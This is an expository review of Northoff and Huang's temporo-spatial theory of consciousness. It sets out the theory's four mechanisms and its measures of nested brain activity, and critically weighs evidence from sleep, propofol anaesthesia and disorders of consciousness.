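# Northoff's temporo-spatial theory of consciousness and the common currency of brain and experience

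## The questions the theory was built to answer

The temporo-spatial theory of consciousness (TTC) is a neuroscientific theory that consciousness depends on how the brain's ongoing activity unfolds in time and spreads through space. Georg Northoff, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of Ottawa, and Zirui Huang, who studies anaesthesia and consciousness at the University of Michigan, proposed it in 2017 in *How do the brain's time and space mediate consciousness*. Northoff has since developed it with Federico Zilio, a philosopher at the University of Padua, among others. Northoff and Huang start with the brain activity already under way when a stimulus, such as a face on a screen, appears, whereas most theories start with the stimulus and look for how the brain responds when someone sees it.

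The temporo-spatial theory has two much better known rivals. Integrated information theory equates consciousness with a certain kind of causal integration within a system, and global neuronal workspace theory equates it with broadcasting information to many parts of the brain at once. In an independent review, *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?*, Páleník (2024) called the temporo-spatial theory relatively marginal beside these two and noted that other researchers have offered little thorough criticism of it. Much of the writing about the theory therefore comes from the people who developed it.

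### Activity with and without a stimulus

The brain stays busy even when a person lies in a scanner with nothing to do. This spontaneous activity continues whether or not there is a stimulus or a task. Researchers usually sample it by recording for several minutes while the person rests with eyes open or closed. The person may be planning dinner during that time, and some researchers regard rest as another task, with stimuli that are internal and unknown.

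Pre-stimulus activity is the brain's ongoing activity just before a stimulus arrives. Northoff and Zilio (2022), in *From Shorter to Longer Timescales*, put it at the last 100 to 1,000 milliseconds. Stimulus-induced activity is the change that follows the stimulus. Its early part lasts until about 200 or 300 milliseconds after the stimulus, and its late part runs from about 300 milliseconds to 500 or more. These divisions reflect how the experiment is set up more than how the brain works, since spontaneous activity continues after a stimulus arrives. Some of it carries over into the response, and much of the theory concerns that carry-over.

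*Investigating ongoing brain oscillations and their influence on conscious perception* describes the near-threshold design, in which the experimenter makes a stimulus so faint that the participant perceives it on about half the trials. Because the stimulus is the same every time, the difference between hits and misses must come from the participant. One obvious possible source is the state of the brain just before the stimulus.

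### What the instruments record, and how fast

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the weak magnetic fields outside the head. Both follow changes from one millisecond to the next but locate their sources only roughly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates activity to within a few millimetres, but it measures blood oxygen, which rises and falls several seconds behind neural activity.

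Researchers sort the fluctuations in these signals by frequency, measured in cycles per second (hertz, Hz). The length of a cycle is one divided by the frequency. The bands below are those of Northoff and Huang. Their edges are conventions and vary slightly between papers.

| Band | Frequency | Length of one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Infraslow | 0.0001–0.1 Hz | 10 seconds to nearly 3 hours |
| Slow | 0.1–1 Hz | 1 to 10 seconds |
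| Delta | 1–4 Hz | 0.25 to 1 second |
| Theta | 5–8 Hz | 0.125 to 0.2 seconds |
| Alpha | 8–12 Hz | 0.083 to 0.125 seconds |
| Beta | 13–30 Hz | 0.033 to 0.077 seconds |
| Gamma | 30–240 Hz | 0.004 to 0.033 seconds |

No single instrument covers this range well. Northoff and Zilio give typical ranges of 0.01 to 0.1 Hz for fMRI and 0.5 to 100 Hz for EEG, which leaves a gap from 0.1 to 0.5 Hz, although EEG with special amplifiers can reach down into the infraslow band. A ten-minute scan captures only six cycles at 0.01 Hz, and ordinary experiments can't reach the very bottom of the infraslow band. A claim that slow and fast activity work together in consciousness may therefore not rest on a single recording of both. Often the evidence for slow activity comes from blood oxygen and the evidence for fast activity from electrical signals, in different people.

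The cycle lengths also matter for interpreting pre-stimulus results. Infraslow cycles last ten seconds or more, so a one-second window covers at most a tenth of a cycle. In that window, a researcher mostly sees whether infraslow activity is rising, falling, near a peak or near a trough.

### What "consciousness" covers

Northoff and Huang treat consciousness as having several dimensions and look for a separate mechanism for each, so their theory depends heavily on how they divide consciousness.

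The level of consciousness is the most familiar dimension. Clinicians place patients on a scale that runs from deep coma, through the minimally conscious state, to alert wakefulness. But "level" has more than one meaning. Huang (2023) explains in *Temporospatial Nestedness in Consciousness* that anaesthetists tend to think of consciousness as a single scale of arousal, while neurologists separate wakefulness, which they call the level, from awareness, which they call the content. On the neurologists' scheme, patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome (formerly called the vegetative state) have wakefulness without awareness, because they open their eyes but are presumably unaware of themselves and their surroundings. Northoff and Huang, however, count these patients among people whose level of consciousness is abnormal. By "level" they must mean something like how far a person has experience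 at all, whatever it is about, rather than how awake the person is. Even in that sense, it is hard to place people on psychedelic drugs on a single scale, because they can be awake and responsive and have richer experience than usual.

The content of consciousness is what an experience is of, such as a face, a heartbeat or a stray thought. The form is how the experience is organised into a content in the foreground and a background around it. Someone reading a sentence at a café table is conscious of the sentence in the foreground, and of the table, the voices and the weight of their own body in the background. Neurologists do not normally list form as a separate dimension. Northoff added it to the theory, having proposed it as a third dimension, beside level and content, some years before 2017.

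Phenomenal features are what an experience is like for the person who has it, such as how red looks or how a pain feels. Access is the person's ability to report a content or use it in thought and action. The two normally occur together, and researchers have long disagreed about whether they ever occur separately. Suppose someone notices a refrigerator's hum only when it stops. They may have heard it all along without having access to it, or their brain may have processed the sound without their experiencing it. Northoff and Huang hold that experience comes first and access results from it. A defender of the workspace theory would reject that order, because on that theory a content becomes conscious by becoming widely available.

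### Neural correlates and the explanatory gap

For about twenty-five years, consciousness researchers have mainly searched for the neural correlates of consciousness. *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency* (Mckilliam, 2024) gives the usual definition: the smallest set of neural processes that is enough for a given conscious state. This definition requires more than correlation, and it excludes neural activity that isn't needed in the set. For example, it excludes activity in the retina, which is an upstream cause of seeing, and the activity that produces a verbal report, which is a downstream effect. Researchers look for correlates of particular contents, such as the experience of red or the taste of pineapple, and of being conscious at all. They keep the word "correlate" partly because it is neutral about what consciousness is, so both dualists and materialists can look for one.

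The definition doesn't fit well with what researchers find. A patch of cortex called the fusiform face area becomes more active when people consciously see faces, damage to it can impair that experience, and stimulating it alters how faces look. Yet nobody supposes that the same patch, kept alive in a dish, would see a face. It can also represent a face without the person being conscious of one. Mckilliam concludes that the open question is what must accompany such content-specific activity for a conscious experience to occur. According to the temporo-spatial theory, it is the organisation of the brain activity already under way when the stimulus arrives.

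The usual method compares trials on which people see a stimulus with trials on which they miss it. Besides the experience itself, the difference between the recordings also reflects brain activity that made seeing more likely beforehand and activity that followed from having seen. Jaan Aru and colleagues therefore proposed separating "prerequisites" and "consequences" from the neural correlate itself, a distinction that *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* takes up. Northoff and Huang use the same terms and add a fourth, "predisposition", for what makes consciousness possible at all.

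Even a perfect list of correlates would leave what the philosopher Joseph Levine called the explanatory gap in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983). Levine compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. Once someone understands how moving molecules melt ice and burn fingers, there is nothing more about heat to explain. The firing of C-fibres may explain why people in pain pull their hands away and cry out, but it seems to leave open why the firing should feel like that, or like anything. The same problem arises for any other brain process proposed in place of C-fibre firing. Levine's argument is about what we can explain, and it does not show that pain is anything over and above the brain process.

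### The two gaps

*Temporo-spatial Theory of Consciousness (TTC)*, a review by Northoff and Zilio (2022), restates and revises the theory and presents it as a response to two gaps in existing research. One is between spontaneous and stimulus-related activity, and the other is between neuronal and phenomenal features.

Northoff objects that theories of consciousness concentrate on the brain's response to a stimulus and leave out the spontaneous activity from which the response grows. In their paper on timescales, Northoff and Zilio call stimulus-induced activity the tip of the iceberg. They point to baseline correction, a habit of data analysis in which researchers set the activity at stimulus onset to zero and measure the response from there. This is harmless if the response simply adds to the prior activity, but it discards relevant information if the size of the response depends on that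 activity (a non-additive interaction).

They use the example of a bang to illustrate how experience depends on what came before. Someone who has been looking at a stadium, or thinking about one, hears the start of a hundred-metre race, while someone in the middle of a forest hears a hunter shooting a deer. The example illustrates this dependence well, but it establishes less than they want. Any theory is compatible with context affecting what people hear, and context might shape unconscious processing just as much. Evidence that the prior state helps determine whether there is an experience at all would favour the temporo-spatial theory, and the near-threshold experiments bear on that question.

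Theorists neglected pre-stimulus effects more than experimenters did. Northoff and Huang could already cite a dozen or so studies of these effects in 2017. The theory's proponents seem to think the neglect continues. In *Beyond task response*, Northoff, Zilio and Zhang (2024) still argue that looking only at evoked responses is not enough to identify the correlates of conscious contents.

The gap between neuronal and phenomenal features closely resembles Levine's explanatory gap. Northoff and Zilio hope to bridge it with a "common currency", meaning temporal and spatial features that brain activity and experience share. This gap is very different from the one between a brain response and the state that preceded it, which experiments can close by showing in detail how the response depends on that state. Someone could finish that work and still not know why any of the activity feels like something.

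### The brain's own time and space

Northoff and Huang write that the brain "constructs" its own time and space. They define the brain's intrinsic time as the duration of its activity, meaning both how long the cycles in each frequency band last and how long a region's activity stays similar to itself (the region's intrinsic neural timescale). They define its intrinsic space as the extension of activity across regions and networks, which depends on the physical wiring between regions and on which regions become active together.

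The theory concerns the time and space intrinsic to the brain's activity, not the perception of time and space. If a region's activity rises and falls every ten seconds, that does not mean the region is judging that ten seconds have passed. Other researchers study the neural correlates of judging durations and distances, but Northoff and Huang set that work aside because they hold that perceiving time and space presupposes the intrinsic kind.

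They also raise an obvious objection. All brain activity takes time and occupies space, as does activity in the liver, so a theory that describes consciousness in temporal and spatial terms looks trivial. They reply by specifying which temporal and spatial features they mean. The reply has several parts, some stronger than others.

They begin by pointing out that brain activity falls within particular frequency ranges, unlike ultrasound, which is faster, or seismic waves, which they describe as slower. The comparison is weak because earthquakes produce waves with periods from a fraction of a second to minutes, well inside the range of the table above, and because falling within a particular frequency range would hardly explain consciousness anyway.

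Brain activity has a fine structure that researchers can measure and that could have been different. Power falls as frequency rises, and the power-law exponent measures how steeply. Timescales differ between regions, from short in sensory cortex to longest in the default-mode network, a set of mostly midline regions that is prominent at rest. The brain's connections form a "small-world" network, in which tightly knit local clusters are only a few steps from one another. Two brains could be equally active on average and still differ in all these respects. The claim that consciousness depends on this structure could therefore turn out to be false, which is enough to answer the charge that it is trivial.

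The claim that most supports the theory is that this structure affects how the brain processes a stimulus. Huang gives the example of someone listening to a story. The brain processes words within hundreds of milliseconds, sentences within a few seconds and paragraphs over tens of seconds, and regions dominated by slower fluctuations handle the longer stretches. Researchers call the span over which a region can combine information its temporal receptive window. The timescales of the brain's own activity therefore affect how it can process events of different lengths. But a machine that transcribes speech also needs short and long windows, so showing that the structure matters for experience requires separate evidence from people who gain or lose consciousness as the structure changes.

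Northoff and Huang also argue more broadly that time and space are the most basic features of nature and the brain is part of nature, so we should understand the brain and consciousness in terms of time and space. This proves too little, since it applies equally to everything else in nature. The measurable structure is a better basis for the theory.

### Four mechanisms, and a change of plan

Northoff and Huang match nestedness with spontaneous activity, alignment mainly with pre-stimulus activity, expansion with early stimulus-induced activity, and globalisation with late stimulus-induced activity. Each of these four mechanisms serves a dimension of consciousness and has a label for its relation to the experience itself. The last column gives the dimension that Northoff and Zilio assigned to each mechanism in their review five years later.

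| Mechanism | What happens in the brain | Dimension, 2017 | Label, 2017 | Dimension, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nestedness | Slower, more widespread activity contains faster, more local activity | Level | Predisposition | Level |
| Alignment | Ongoing activity adjusts to the timing of events in the body and the world | Content and form | Prerequisite | Form |
| Expansion | The effect of a stimulus lasts longer and spreads further | Phenomenal features | Correlate | Phenomenal content |
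| Globalisation | Activity spreads to lateral frontal and parietal cortex | Access and report | Consequence | Access |

Under the 2017 labels, only expansion is a neural correlate of consciousness in the strict sense. Nestedness makes consciousness possible, alignment prepares for a particular content, and globalisation comes afterwards and lets the person report that content.

The row for alignment shows where the theory changed. In 2017 alignment explained both content and form. Over short periods, the match between a stimulus's timing and the phase of ongoing activity helped select which content became conscious. Over long periods, the brain's adjustment to the rhythms of body and world supplied the background, and so the form. By 2022 alignment explained only form, and expansion explained content. This partly restores Northoff's older scheme, which, as Páleník recounts, kept form as a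 dimension separate from content until the 2017 version merged them. Later work keeps the new division. *As without so within* (Northoff and colleagues, 2023) uses alignment to explain how the foreground of experience relates to its background in the environment. The contents page of Northoff's *From Brain Dynamics to the Mind* (2024) puts form and level together in one chapter and contents in another.

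Huang has kept the 2017 arrangement. His 2023 account of alignment still opens with the case of a single faint sound that a person hears only if it arrives at the right phase of spontaneous activity. The theory's two founders therefore classify the same experiments under different mechanisms, so which experiments support alignment depends on whose version of it is meant.

The choice of label matters because each implies a different claim about pre-stimulus activity. *Using brain stimulation to disentangle neural correlates of conscious vision* defines a neural prerequisite as something necessary but not sufficient for an experience. On this definition, if the same final brain process could somehow arise without the prerequisite, the experience would be unchanged. This fits the 2017 version of the theory, in which pre-stimulus activity helps a stimulus become conscious, but not the later versions.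 In their paper on timescales, Northoff and Zilio deny that pre-stimulus activity merely influences content and make its interaction with the stimulus central to the correlate itself. Zilio (2025), in *From pre-stimulus activity to the contents of consciousness*, holds that this interaction gives the contents of experience their subjective nature. If so, the same experience could not arise without the interaction. An experiment showing only that pre-stimulus activity predicts who will see a faint stimulus cannot distinguish this much bolder claim from the 2017 one.

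## Nestedness and the level of consciousness

Northoff and Huang base their account of the level of consciousness on the brain's spontaneous activity. They hold that people can be conscious only if this activity is nested, with fast, local fluctuations inside slow, widespread ones. They cannot measure nestedness directly, so they infer it from several measures that other researchers devised for other purposes. A brain can score high on one of these measures and low on another.

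### The power-law exponent

Over wide stretches of the spectrum of spontaneous activity, the power P at frequency f roughly follows a power law:

P(f) ∝ 1/f^β

On a graph with logarithmic axes, the power law is a straight line with slope −β, and researchers often estimate the exponent β by fitting that line. If β is 0, all frequencies have equal power, as in the "white noise" that measuring equipment adds. If β is 1, the signal is "pink noise". If β is 2, the signal behaves like a random walk, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step.

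The power at 0.01 Hz (a cycle of 100 seconds) is (0.1/0.01)^β, or 10^β, times the power at 0.1 Hz (a cycle of 10 seconds). The slower frequency has 10 times as much power when β is 1 and 100 times as much when β is 2. The same ratios hold between 1 Hz and 10 Hz, or any other two frequencies a factor of ten apart, which is why researchers call such activity scale-free.

Many papers report a related number, the Hurst exponent H. *Optimal Organization of Functional Connectivity Networks for Segregation and Integration* explains that when H is between 0.5 and 1, a high value will probably be followed by another high one, and when H is below 0.5, the signal tends to switch between high and low. An H above 0.5 indicates long-range temporal correlations, meaning that the signal's current value is still related to its values much earlier. At 0.5 there are no such correlations. For signals whose average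 and spread stay constant, β equals 2H − 1, so an H of 0.9 corresponds to a β of 0.8.

None of this establishes nesting. A power spectrum shows how strong each frequency is but not how the frequencies are timed relative to one another. A computer can make pink noise by adding waves of every frequency with random starting points, and the slow waves in it have no influence on the fast ones. Liu, Ward and colleagues (2014), in *Scale-Free Functional Connectivity of the Brain Is Maintained in Anesthetized Healthy Participants*, acknowledge that adding simple random processes that run on different scales can also produce something that looks like a power law.

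### The autocorrelation window

To find a region's intrinsic neural timescale, researchers correlate its activity with a copy of itself shifted by some lag. The correlation is 1 with no shift and falls as the lag grows. The autocorrelation window summarises how fast this happens. *The brain and its time* describes several versions. In EEG and MEG studies, the window is the lag at which the correlation drops to half its maximum, or to 1/e (about 0.37). In some fMRI studies, it is instead the area under the curve up to where the correlation reaches zero. *Cross-species evidence for the refinement of intrinsic neural timescales* (2025) likens the first version to a half-life.

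The length of the window depends on the threshold chosen to define it. If the correlation in a recording decays exponentially and reaches 1/e after 50 milliseconds, it reaches one half after about 35. The measure is also in some tension with the power law, because a strictly scale-free signal has no typical timescale. The window a researcher obtains from such a signal depends partly on the length of the recording and on which slow frequencies the researcher filtered out.

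*Selective control of prefrontal neural timescales by parietal cortex* (2026) describes how timescales lengthen from early to higher areas even within the visual system. In *The Brain's Intrinsic Spatiotemporal Structure and its Potential Application in Artificial Intelligence*, Golesorkhi (2021) relates the gradient across the whole cortex to its division into a sensory periphery and a core of association networks. The default-mode network, at the slow end of this gradient, also has the strongest infraslow activity.

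### Phase-amplitude coupling

The most direct measure of nesting in time is phase-amplitude coupling, the main form of cross-frequency coupling. Researchers filter a recording twice, once to find the phase φ of a slow wave (the point it has reached in its cycle) and once to find the amplitude A of a faster rhythm. One common measure combines them over N moments:

M = |(1/N) Σ A_t e^(iφ_t)|

Each moment gives an arrow whose length is the amplitude of the fast rhythm and whose direction is the phase of the slow wave. M is the length of the average arrow. If the fast rhythm is equally strong throughout the slow cycle, the arrows cancel and M is close to zero. M is large when the fast rhythm swells at one point in the cycle, because the longest arrows then point in roughly the same direction.

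M does not depend on where in the cycle the swelling occurs. Alpha activity that is strongest at the troughs of a slow wave can have the same M as activity strongest at the peaks, because only the direction of the average arrow differs. The evidence from anaesthesia depends on this difference between troughs and peaks.

### Small-world organisation

Northoff and Huang rely on network measures for nesting in space. Researchers treat brain regions as nodes and link two nodes if their activity is correlated strongly enough or if nerve fibres join them. A node's clustering coefficient C is the share of possible links among its neighbours that exist. A node with six neighbours has 15 possible links among them, so if nine exist, its C is 0.6. The path length L is the average number of links on the shortest route between two nodes.

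Researchers compare both values with those of a random network that has the same number of nodes and links:

σ = (C/C_random) / (L/L_random)

A small-world network has a σ above 1 because it is far more clustered than the random network and its routes are about as short. This property differs from being "spatially scale-free", although Northoff and Huang treat the two almost interchangeably. A network is scale-free if its node degrees (the number of links each node has) follow a power law, so that most nodes have few links and a few hubs have very many. A small-world network need not have such hubs.

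### Why nestedness is a predisposition

If these measures are consistent with one another, they form a single picture. Infraslow fluctuations extend over large parts of the cortex, while faster rhythms stay more local. If the phase of the slow fluctuations governs the strength of the fast ones, brief local events take place inside longer, wider ones. The network is arranged similarly, with small modules inside larger ones, and regions in different parts of it run at different speeds.

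Northoff and Huang link nestedness to the level of consciousness because both are global. Whether someone is conscious does not depend on what they are conscious of, and consciousness continues across short and long stretches of time. Nestedness is also a feature of the brain's activity as a whole, whatever the content. The resemblance is weak evidence on its own, since the brain's total energy use is global too. Northoff and Huang recognize this problem and insist that the structure of the activity matters, not the amount of activity or metabolism. They also concede that glucose metabolism predicts the level of consciousness well in unresponsive patients, and suggest that the brain needs the energy to build the structure. Structure and energy use may be hard to separate in practice. *Glucose metabolism echoes long-range temporal correlations in the human brain* (2026) compares the Hurst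 exponent with glucose use across brain regions and across people, and links the two.

Northoff and Huang call nestedness a predisposition of consciousness, meaning that it is necessary for consciousness but may not be sufficient. They also claim that the level of consciousness rises and falls with the degree of nestedness. A conscious person without nestedness would refute the first claim, whereas an unconscious person with fully intact nestedness would count against only the second. Most studies of sleep and anaesthesia bear on the second claim.

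### The dynamic repertoire and the critical point

Northoff and Huang connect nestedness with the brain's "dynamic repertoire", the range of configurations that its activity passes through. They expect a more nested brain to have a larger repertoire and to respond in more varied ways to stimuli, including magnetic pulses.

Pablo Barttfeld and colleagues (2015) looked for such a repertoire with fMRI in monkeys, awake and under anaesthesia. In the awake monkeys, the pattern of correlations between regions kept changing and often differed from the anatomical wiring. Under anaesthesia, the most common patterns followed the wiring more closely and were less small-world. Northoff and Huang cite a similar result in anaesthetised people. These findings fit the idea of a shrunken repertoire well, because a brain whose activity merely follows its wiring has fewer possible configurations.

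The small-world result is less secure. Liu and colleagues cite other work in which anaesthetised brains stayed small-world. In EEG recordings, *Functional Brain Network Topology Discriminates between Patients with Minimally Conscious State* found more clustering in patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome than in minimally conscious patients, along with weaker connections between the frontal and parietal regions of the two hemispheres. High clustering is one of the two properties that define a small-world network, yet the less conscious patients had more of it. A 2026 review, *The perioperative sensory–cognitive interface*, concludes that propofol reduces integration and changes how the network divides into communities, rather than simply lowering all correlations.

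Northoff and Huang also propose that the repertoire is largest near a "critical point", the physicists' term for the boundary between two kinds of behaviour in a system. Liu and colleagues explain it with a pile of sand. A grain falling on a flat pile moves only its neighbours, while a pile that is too steep collapses. At a slope in between, one more grain can set off rearrangements of any size, and a pile tends towards that slope by itself. The sizes of the avalanches then follow a power law, so some researchers take power laws in the brain as a sign of criticality.

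Northoff and Huang hypothesise that the level of consciousness falls as the brain moves away from its critical point, which they say remains to be tested. Liu and colleagues favour almost the opposite view, that a healthy brain stays critical in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, and that criticality gives it the ability to regain consciousness. They add that a sand pile at its critical slope is clearly not conscious. Direct evidence doesn't favour a simple link between criticality and consciousness either. A review, *Why Brain Criticality Is Clinically Relevant*, lists a study that used electrodes inside the brains of two people with epilepsy, in which avalanches of activity did not clearly follow a power law in wakefulness, dreaming sleep or deep sleep.

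### Scale-free activity in sleep

Sleep offers a test of the graded claim because the same healthy brain passes through several states in one night. Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2013), in *Breakdown of long-range temporal dependence in default mode and attention networks*, used fMRI to track long-range temporal correlations from wakefulness to deep sleep. According to a summary in *Characterizing Rapid Fluctuations of Resting State Functional Connectivity*, they scanned 39 healthy adults for about 52 minutes each (1,505 images) and estimated the Hurst exponent, a measure of these correlations. The correlations weakened gradually as sleep deepened, especially in the default-mode and attention networks.

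Northoff and Huang use this as their main evidence from sleep. They also cite *Propagated infra-slow intrinsic brain activity reorganizes across wake and slow wave sleep*, but that study examined how infraslow activity travels between regions, not how steep the spectrum is. Tagliazucchi and colleagues suggest that the long-range correlations they found might come from the thoughts people have while lying awake. This would be awkward for the theory, because the correlations would then be a product of conscious contents rather than a condition that has to be in place whatever the contents are.

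EEG shows the reverse trend. *Why Brain Criticality Is Clinically Relevant* also lists a study of 22 healthy adults whose Hurst exponent was higher in deep sleep than in other stages. The results probably differ because EEG and fMRI cover different frequencies. Deep sleep brings large waves slower than 4 Hz, which lie at the slow end of what ordinary EEG can record, so the EEG spectrum becomes steeper. Those waves are much too fast for fMRI, which covers the infraslow range, where the spectrum becomes flatter.

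So scale-free activity declines in sleep in one frequency range but not in another. Northoff and Huang describe the fMRI result as a reduction of scale-free activity and the surplus of slow waves in EEG as a "misbalance" between low and high frequencies. Both could be departures from a healthy optimum, but then the theory needs to specify the optimum for each range in advance. Otherwise either a steeper or a flatter spectrum can count as lost nestedness.

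### Alpha waves and slow waves under propofol

Phase-amplitude coupling comes closer to the literal meaning of nestedness. Patrick Purdon and colleagues (2013) recorded EEG from ten healthy volunteers while slowly raising and then lowering the dose of propofol, a common anaesthetic. They played clicks and words every four seconds to track when the volunteers stopped and resumed responding. Alpha activity was strongest at the troughs of slow waves (below 1 Hz) during the transitions into and out of unconsciousness, and at the peaks during profound unconsciousness. Northoff and Huang add that this relationship predicted the return of consciousness.

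They take the trough pattern as the mark of a normal level of consciousness, which goes beyond the result. *Electroencephalography*, a review of the method's uses around surgery, places the trough pattern in the transition to unconsciousness. The volunteers who showed it had propofol in their blood. An undrugged waking brain has neither the strong frontal alpha rhythm nor the large slow waves that propofol produces, so the experiment compares light and deep drug effects more than it compares consciousness and unconsciousness.

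The strength of the coupling is an even greater problem for the graded claim. *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation* describes slow waves that strongly modulate alpha activity in profound unconsciousness. Neurons fire in brief bursts during one part of the slow wave and are nearly silent for the rest of it. Fast activity is therefore very tightly nested within slow activity even though consciousness is absent.

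A defender of the theory could plausibly reply that consciousness requires nesting in both time and space, and that the unconscious brain is nested only in time. The same paper reports that the slow waves appear over the whole scalp but are decoupled between cortical regions. But this reply gives up coupling strength as a measure of the level of consciousness.

The switch from troughs to peaks may also have a more local cause. *Thalamocortical control of propofol phase-amplitude coupling*, a modelling study, attributes the trough pattern to alpha activity generated within the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and the peak pattern to added input from the cortex. It also notes that the peak pattern appears in more regions of the cortex. The change Purdon and colleagues saw could thus indicate which circuit drives the alpha rhythm, and only indirectly whether the person is conscious.

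*Normal Brain Response to Propofol in Advance of Recovery* describes a further complication, a patient diagnosed with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome who nevertheless had phase-amplitude coupling over the parietal cortex. The coupling disappeared under propofol, as it might in a healthy person. Most other features of the EEG returned to their earlier pattern afterwards, but the coupling did not. The patient later recovered. The coupling may have been an early sign of recovery, or the patient may already have been conscious but unable to show it, and we can't tell which from a single case.

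### Scale-free networks in anaesthesia and after brain injury

Liu and colleagues provide the hardest case for the theory. They compared eight healthy volunteers, scanned before, during and after propofol sedation, with five patients who had been unresponsive for six to ten weeks after brain injury or other damage. The sedated volunteers and the patients were presumably all unconscious, so if the level of consciousness depends on scale-free organisation, both groups should have lost that organisation.

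The researchers divided each brain into about 2,000 nodes and counted how many others each node was linked to (its degree). In seven of the volunteers, node degree followed a power law in all three states (they excluded the eighth for noisy data). The fit explained about 90 per cent of the variation in degree during wakefulness, 85 per cent under sedation and 90 per cent after recovery. Node degree did not follow a power law in any of the patients, but node volume still did. Liu and colleagues compare this to severe weather, which disrupts traffic between airports without changing the airports' size.

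Northoff and Huang report this result but do not spell out the difficulty, which is that sedated volunteers who no longer responded to commands had kept the organisation that is supposed to fix the level of consciousness. The first of three ways to keep the theory is to fall back on the claim that this organisation is necessary for consciousness, so that a sleeping or sedated brain keeps its predisposition and lacks something else. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' view that scale-free organisation reflects the capacity to recover. But the theory ties nestedness to the level of consciousness in order to explain why people like the sedated volunteers are not conscious, and on this reading nestedness explains only who could be.

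Alternatively, defenders can say that other parts of nestedness fail under propofol, such as long-distance correlations between regions. That may well be right, but it makes nestedness a set of measures, any one of which may fail. Claims about such a set are very hard to refute unless someone decides beforehand which measures count.

Or they can dispute the evidence on several grounds. The volunteers performed a memory task in a 1.5-tesla scanner, while the patients were at rest in a 3-tesla scanner. To allow for the stronger signal at 3 tesla, the researchers counted two nodes as linked at a correlation of 0.2 in volunteers and 0.4 in patients. When they applied a stricter statistical test for power laws, node degree failed it. "Scale-free" here also refers to links between regions, so the study doesn't show what happened to the power spectrum. The dose was 2 micrograms of propofol per millilitre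 of blood plasma, about half of what surgical patients received in a later study, and this difference matters a great deal.

### Timescales that lengthen and shorten

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Timescales of Intrinsic BOLD Signal Dynamics and Functional Connectivity*, used fMRI to measure timescales, or how long brain activity stays similar to itself, in three groups. They gave 23 healthy volunteers light and then deep propofol sedation, at about 1 and 1.9 micrograms per millilitre. Under deep sedation, when the volunteers no longer responded to speech, their timescales were longer than in wakefulness. In 12 surgical patients at 4 micrograms per millilitre, timescales were shorter than in wakefulness. They were also shorter in 21 patients with disorders of consciousness than in 28 healthy people.

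Timescales therefore do not change steadily as loss of consciousness deepens. Huang and colleagues suggest that sedation first makes neighbouring neurons fire together, which lengthens local timescales and hampers long-distance communication, and that at surgical doses even the local coordination collapses. Long-distance connectivity fell as sedation took hold and was low in deep anaesthesia and in the patients, so it follows the level of consciousness better than timescales do.

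*Breakdown in the temporal and spatial organization of spontaneous brain activity* (2018), an fMRI study of general anaesthesia, claims support for the temporo-spatial theory because the distribution of long-range correlations across the brain changes. Northoff and Huang might similarly answer that the hierarchy of fast and slow regions matters, rather than the average timescale. The sedation data give that answer little support. Huang and colleagues looked at ten networks separately, and all ten changed in much the same way. They did not test the hierarchy directly, but that result does not suggest that it had broken down.

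The pattern in EEG is different again. Zilio and colleagues reported in 2021 that the autocorrelation window lengthened in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. It did not lengthen in people with motor disorders, such as locked-in syndrome, in which patients are conscious but almost completely paralysed. This control rules out an inability to move as the explanation for the longer window. The team related the long windows to a loss of sensory processing.

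| State, compared with wakefulness | fMRI | EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Deep sleep | Weaker long-range correlations (Tagliazucchi and colleagues) | Higher Hurst exponent; longer window |
| Deep propofol sedation | Longer timescales (Huang and colleagues) | – |
| General anaesthesia | Shorter timescales (Huang and colleagues) | Longer window |
| Disorders of consciousness | Shorter timescales (Huang and colleagues) | Longer window in unresponsive patients |

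If consciousness increases with nesting, more nesting can't simply mean longer timescales, because unconscious people have the longest timescales in the EEG column. A more promising idea is that consciousness needs a mixture of short and long timescales, and that people lose it when one kind takes over. The short windows of sensory regions would then matter as much as the long ones of the default-mode network. Testing this would require measuring the spread of timescales in the same people with both instruments.

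Timescales also vary among people who are awake, so a longer timescale than usual could mean many things besides a lower level of consciousness. Lechner and Northoff (2023), in *Prolonged Intrinsic Neural Timescales Dissociate from Phase Coherence in Schizophrenia*, found longer timescales in 70 patients with schizophrenia than in 64 controls. *Human attention-guided visual perception is governed by rhythmic oscillations and aperiodic timescales* (2025) reports that timescales shorten while people direct their attention and lengthen while they keep a target in mind. Timescales also respond to the environment during sleep. *Auditory inputs modulate intrinsic neuronal timescales during sleep* (2023) reports that sounds alter them in sleeping people.

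Relations between measures may be more informative than any single measure. In a doctoral thesis at Padua, Buccellato found that in conscious people, places on the scalp with longer timescales had slower alpha rhythms. Buccellato predicted that this relation would break down when people lose consciousness.

### Arousal and experience

In ordinary sleep and under most anaesthetics, people lose arousal and experience together, so a measure that follows one will seem to follow the other. Rapid eye movement (REM) sleep separates them, because sleepers are hard to rouse and often have vivid dreams. Here too, whether the EEG follows experience or arousal depends on the frequency range. *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity* (2025) reports recordings in which delta power rose across the scalp in deep sleep and returned to waking levels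 in REM sleep, so it followed experience rather than responsiveness. Above about 30 Hz, however, the spectrum is steeper in REM sleep than in wakefulness, which looks more like an effect of arousal.

Ketamine also separates the two, since people under it can be unresponsive and still dream. Colombo, Napolitani and colleagues (2019) gave three groups of five volunteers xenon, propofol or ketamine until they stopped responding, and asked them afterwards what they had experienced. The EEG spectrum between 1 and 40 Hz became steeper in everyone who received xenon or propofol, and these volunteers reported no experience. The volunteers given ketamine reported experiences, and the overall steepness of their spectrum stayed close to its waking value. This is the best evidence that the power-law exponent tracks something more than arousal. But the study had only five people per drug, and the drugs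 differ in chemistry as well as in their effect on experience. It also supports a link between consciousness and a flatter EEG spectrum, which isn't obviously the same as a more nested one.

Patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome are awake but show no signs of consciousness. Their brains' timescales and networks differ from those of healthy people, and arousal cannot fully explain these differences. But the patients also have severe brain damage, which could change both timescales and networks independently of any loss of consciousness.

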